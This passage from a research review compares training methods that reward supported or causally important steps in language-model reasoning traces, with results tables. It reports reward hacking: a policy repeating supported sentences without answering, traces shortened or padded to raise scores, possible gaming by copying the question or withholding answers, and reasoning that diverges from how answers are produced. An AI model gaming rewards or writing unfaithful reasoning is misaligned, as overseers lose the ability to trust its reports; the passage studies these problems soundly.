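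Part of that rise may come from brevity. The checker is instructed to reject any sentence that only states a plan or repeats something, so a policy can raise its score by leaving such sentences out. In the published counts, GSM8K traces with right answers averaged 1.18 unsupported steps after outcome-only training and 0.74 after FaithRL, while supported steps fell from 3.14 to 2.88. The solutions became shorter and had fewer steps to reject, which may or may not mean they had fewer errors. Because the reference solution served as the evidence, the checker could also count a valid alternative route as unsupported, as happens under step matching.

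Llama-3.3-70B was both the training checker and the judge, so the policy may have learned what this one model accepts. The experiment also added sentence weights and a new outcome reward to GRPO at the same time. Adding only the weights lowered accuracy to 77.8%, and adding only the reward lowered it to 79.8%. Gui and colleagues report answer accuracy for these two variants but not sentence support, so it is unclear how much of the gain in support came from checking sentences.

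### Resampling after an unsupported sentence

*Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* introduced the other FaithRL. It trained three small models, with 0.6 to 1.7 billion parameters, to answer questions about a supplied text, using 8,000 questions from HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA. A separate program, HHEM-2.1, checked each sentence of the trace against the text. On 200 responses with human labels, the program's precision was 86% and its recall was 83%.

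The process reward is again per step, but it penalises unsupported sentences even when the answer is right:

| Final answer | Sentence | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Supported and new | 1 |
| Right | Supported but repeats an earlier one | 0.8, then 0.6, falling to 0 |
| Right | Unsupported | −1 |
| Wrong | Any | −1 |

The reward also penalizes repeated strings of words. The sliding scale in the second row is a response to reward hacking. When asked whether the director of *Wild City* or the director of *Codine* was born earlier, one policy repeatedly wrote that Ringo Lam directed *Wild City* and Henri Colpi directed *Codine*. It mentioned both dates of birth but never compared them. The text supported nearly every sentence, but the trace didn't answer the question.

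The second part of the method is resampling. When the checker finds an unsupported sentence, the program cuts the trace just before it and has the policy continue from there. Training then uses both versions. Because they share the same opening, any difference in their rewards comes from the text after the cut, so the policy learns to prefer the better continuation. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, distilled from DeepSeek-R1, the new version received a higher reward than the old one in 83% of cases.

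The main results are for final answers. The accuracy below is an F1 score for the overlap between the policy's answer and the reference answer, averaged over five datasets. The judge was Qwen3-32B, which is unrelated to HHEM-2.1.

| Starting model | Accuracy, outcome only | Accuracy, FaithRL | Supported answers, outcome only | Supported answers, FaithRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 38.7 | 62.3 | 77.3% | 79.8% |
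| Qwen3-0.6B | 63.7 | 65.1 | 80.0% | 83.5% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 69.9 | 73.7 | 81.8% | 91.5% |

The DeepSeek model scored 44.9 before training, so outcome-only training made it less accurate. Its comparison is therefore a poor guide to what a well-run outcome reward can do. In the Qwen3-0.6B comparison, accuracy was closer to equal, and the share of supported answers rose by 3.5 points.

The evidence about the steps themselves is weaker. Among traces with correct answers on NewsQA, a set of questions about news articles, the judge found 21.0% of the DeepSeek model's sentences unsupported before training and 7.5% after FaithRL. For Qwen3-1.7B, the share fell from 8.3% to 5.4%. These figures compare FaithRL with the untrained models. The comparison with outcome-only training comes from training curves for the DeepSeek model, in which the share of traces with no unsupported sentences fell during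 outcome-only training and rose during FaithRL.

Trace length probably explains some of the difference between the curves, because a longer trace has more chances to contain an unsupported sentence. In training, the DeepSeek policy generated 337 tokens per sample with FaithRL and 1,027 with GRPO. Reusing the openings of old traces saves some tokens, but can hardly account for the whole gap. The per-sentence rates in the previous paragraph adjust for length, and the same rates for the outcome-trained policy would show how much of the difference is due to length.

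Resampling also seems to matter more than the sentence scores. Without resampling, 67.2% of the DeepSeek policy's answers had support, a lower share than after outcome-only training.

The researchers argue that unsupported sentences do harm even when the answer is right, because the same misreading can make the answer to another question wrong. To test this, they showed GPT-5.2 traces that had right answers but contained unsupported sentences, and asked it to write new questions that exploited the mistakes. The untrained DeepSeek model gave unsupported answers to 59.5% of these questions. This figure is inflated, because the researchers kept only the most damaging of five questions for each trace. On these questions, FaithRL's lead over GRPO in supported answers grew from 6.5 points to 12.6, but its lead in accuracy shrank from 17.8 points to 8.5. The test therefore gives only mixed support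 to the idea that better-supported steps protect a policy from such questions.

### Rewarding the share of supported steps

Pham and colleagues ran the simplest of the three comparisons. They trained Qwen3 models of three sizes with GRPO, once with a reward for the answer and once with an added process reward for the whole trace:

reward = format + answer F1 + supported steps / all steps.

The format term is 0 for a trace with numbered steps and a final answer, and −1 otherwise. A step counts as supported if the passages state its claims or if the claims follow from the passages by valid deduction. Two of the four training datasets consist of exam questions about arguments. The checker was a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model fine-tuned on labelled traces.

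In the results below, "deduction" means the exam questions and "retrieval" means questions that combine facts from several passages. Two judges scored the average share of supported steps.

| Model size | Training | Answer F1, deduction | Answer F1, retrieval | Supported steps, Qwen3.5 judge | Supported steps, Gemma 4 judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | None | 50.7 | 17.7 | 67.7% | 68.2% |
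| 1.7B | Answer only | 53.5 | 39.1 | 63.6% | 64.8% |
| 1.7B | With process reward | 56.0 | 40.1 | 74.6% | 74.1% |
| 4B | None | 69.5 | 49.1 | 77.3% | 74.3% |
| 4B | Answer only | 70.2 | 53.8 | 77.7% | 75.6% |
| 4B | With process reward | 72.3 | 55.2 | 78.7% | 76.2% |
| 8B | None | 69.7 | 53.2 | 78.3% | 78.4% |
| 8B | Answer only | 73.5 | 60.2 | 76.1% | 77.5% |
| 8B | With process reward | 73.9 | 63.5 | 79.1% | 79.8% |

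In the smallest model, the answer reward more than doubled the score on retrieval questions, while the share of supported steps fell by 3 to 4 points. With the process reward, that share was 9 to 11 points higher than with the answer reward alone, but accuracy was only 1 to 2.5 points higher. In the larger models, the gain in supported steps was 0.6 to 3 points. The averages include traces with wrong answers, so a small part of each gain may reflect higher accuracy.

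Three models labelled the checker's training data by agreement. One was Qwen3.5-27B, which later served as a judge, and another was a Gemma 4 model from the same family as the second judge. The reward and the measurement could therefore both have missed errors that models from these two families fail to catch.

Like other averages over steps, this reward rises when the model pads its trace, for example with sentences that only quote the passages. The evaluation metric is the same kind of average, so padding would improve it too. Comparing the lengths of the two policies' traces, or the share of traces with no unsupported step, would show whether this happened.

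### Whether the answer depends on the trace

None of these studies examines whether the trace produced the answer. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues at Stanford, 2026) addresses this question and introduces two measures.

The first, causal importance, shows how far the answer changes when the trace is cut short. Let p_k be the probability that the policy gives its final answer after only the first k tokens of the trace, and p_T the probability after all T tokens. Causal importance is the average over k of the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two:

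H((p_k + p_T)/2) − (H(p_k) + H(p_T))/2,

where H(p) is the uncertainty of an event with probability p. The divergence is 0 when the two probabilities are equal. If the policy would give its answer with a probability of 0.9 before reasoning, and the probability never moves, causal importance is 0. If the probability is 0.1 for the first half of the trace and 0.9 for the second half, it is about 0.27, measured in bits.

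The score depends on when in the trace the probability rises. If it jumps from 0.1 to 0.9 after the first tenth of the trace, and the policy spends the rest checking its work, the score is only about 0.05. Yu and colleagues interpret scores near zero as a sign that the answer was fixed before the policy began to write. This will often be right, but a trace can also score low because its decisive step comes early.

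The second measure, sufficiency, is whether a reader can recover the answer from the trace alone. A program deletes the stated answer from the trace. GPT-4o-mini then follows the remaining reasoning to an answer, once with the question and once without it. The trace scores 1 if the two answers agree and 0 if they don't. A trace that says only "apply the operations in order" scores 0, because a reader who can't see the question has nothing to apply them to.

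The researchers used GRPO with an outcome reward to train a separate Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct policy on each of 40 tasks from ReasoningGym, a collection of puzzles and exercises with automatic answer checks. Causal importance fell on 19 tasks and ended below 0.1 on 18. Sufficiency fell on 17. Each measure held steady or rose on slightly more than half the tasks, so the title's "do not guarantee" is a fair summary.

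To help explain the low scores, Yu and colleagues trained a second set of policies to answer immediately, without reasoning. On tasks where both measures had ended below 0.15, these policies were about 5 points more accurate on average than the ones that wrote reasoning traces. On the other tasks, the policies that reasoned were about 18 points more accurate. The outcome reward had apparently preserved useful reasoning and let the rest decay. In an extreme case, a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, trained on the number puzzle Futoshiki, ended up writing only the placeholder "reasoning process here" from its prompt.

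Causal importance and sufficiency both rose reliably only where accuracy rose by more than 50 points. They also rose on the hardest level of the MATH competition problems, where accuracy went from 11% to 56%, causal importance from 0.23 to 0.51 and sufficiency from 0.23 to 0.42. Results on puzzles that a small model can learn to answer directly may therefore be weak evidence about competition mathematics, which is harder to do without written working.

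### Raising both measures

Yu and colleagues tried two remedies. For the first, they chose eight tasks on which both measures were near zero and had OpenAI's o3-mini write solutions as a teacher would. The policy learned to imitate the reasoning in these solutions, but not the final answers, before the usual outcome-only training. At the end of training, the approximate averages were:

| Expert traces | Causal importance | Sufficiency |
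|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 | Below 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | 0.18–0.28 | 0.45–0.5 |
| 64 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| 512 | 0.4 | 0.75 |

Even two examples made a clear difference. With 64 examples on a manipulation task, the policy wrote out each intermediate matrix, where before it had given only a general plan. The effect resembles that of the supervised starting point in the 2022 experiment, where imitating human solutions was associated with fewer flawed traces. Accuracy also rose, from about 30% without expert traces to between 50% and 63% with the larger sets, so this isn't a comparison at equal accuracy.

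The second remedy needs no expert. It adds one of the two measures to the outcome reward as a process reward for the whole trace:

reward = outcome + weight × measure.

A weight of 1 worked best. At that weight, a right answer adds 1 to the reward and a sufficient trace adds another 1, so a wrong answer with a sufficient trace gets the same reward as a right answer with an insufficient one. To save computation, the researchers calculated causal importance at ten points in the trace instead of at every token.

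In their training curves, both measures ended higher than with the outcome reward alone, and final accuracy was about the same. Three more runs with a reward for causal importance, at a weight of 0.8, learned more slowly at first but also matched the outcome-only accuracy. These results come closer to a comparison at equal accuracy than the expert traces do.

A policy could raise sufficiency without reasoning better by copying the question into its trace, since the reader would then have the question both times. Yu and colleagues therefore also scored the traces with every paraphrase of the question removed, and sufficiency still rose. However, GPT-4o-mini was used for both the reward and the measurement, so the policy may have adapted to that reader. A second reader, GPT-4.1-mini, gave nearly identical scores for policies trained without the extra reward, but this check matters most for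 policies trained with it, because those are the ones that could have adapted to GPT-4o-mini.

Causal importance involves no judge, but a policy could raise it by learning to withhold its answer whenever the trace stops early. The best evidence against both kinds of gaming is that rewarding either measure generally raised the other. Merely withholding the answer would not make a policy's traces easier for a reader to follow.

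### Valid but unused, used but invalid

A trace can score high on both measures and still be invalid, because neither measure involves checking whether the steps are correct. In the 2022 trace about Sam's bread sale, two mistakes cancelled out. If the policy took its answer from that trace, cutting the trace short would change the answer, so causal importance would be high. A reader who followed the same steps would also get 55, so sufficiency would be 1.

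Valid reasoning can also have no effect on the model's answer. A policy that has memorized the answer to a textbook problem can write a flawless derivation but still produce the answer from memory. Every judge and theorem prover would accept the derivation, but its causal importance would be 0.

The Stanford results therefore don't show that the extra rewards made steps more valid. They bear on justification, which is one part of validity. A trace that leaves out more than a reader can fill in scores low on sufficiency, so a policy has to fill such gaps to earn the sufficiency reward. Yu and colleagues call the measure permissive because a trace can pass without containing every necessary step. They also found that traces with high scores were more likely to include concrete steps and calculations, but they didn't count how many of these were wrong.

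Causal importance matters because it affects how well a count of valid steps measures the reasoning behind the answer. If the answer doesn't depend on the trace, a process reward can improve the written steps without changing how the model produces the answer. The reverse may have happened in the logic puzzles, where the outcome-trained policy was usually right despite unsound traces. Baker and colleagues raised a related objection in 2025, that rewarding a model for how its reasoning looks can make the written reasoning diverge from what the model actually does.

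*Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* examined support and influence together in one experiment. It deleted sentences one at a time to find the one whose removal made the answer least predictable, then found the sentence that mattered most to that one, and so on back to the supplied text. In traces with right answers, the unsupported share of the sentences on this path fell from 19.3% to 5.0% for the DeepSeek model and from 7.0% to 4.9% for Qwen3-1.7B, so the improvement reached the sentences that the answer seemed to depend on. But the baseline was again the untrained model, and the experiment did not include the outcome-trained policy, which is the baseline that matters for judging the reward.
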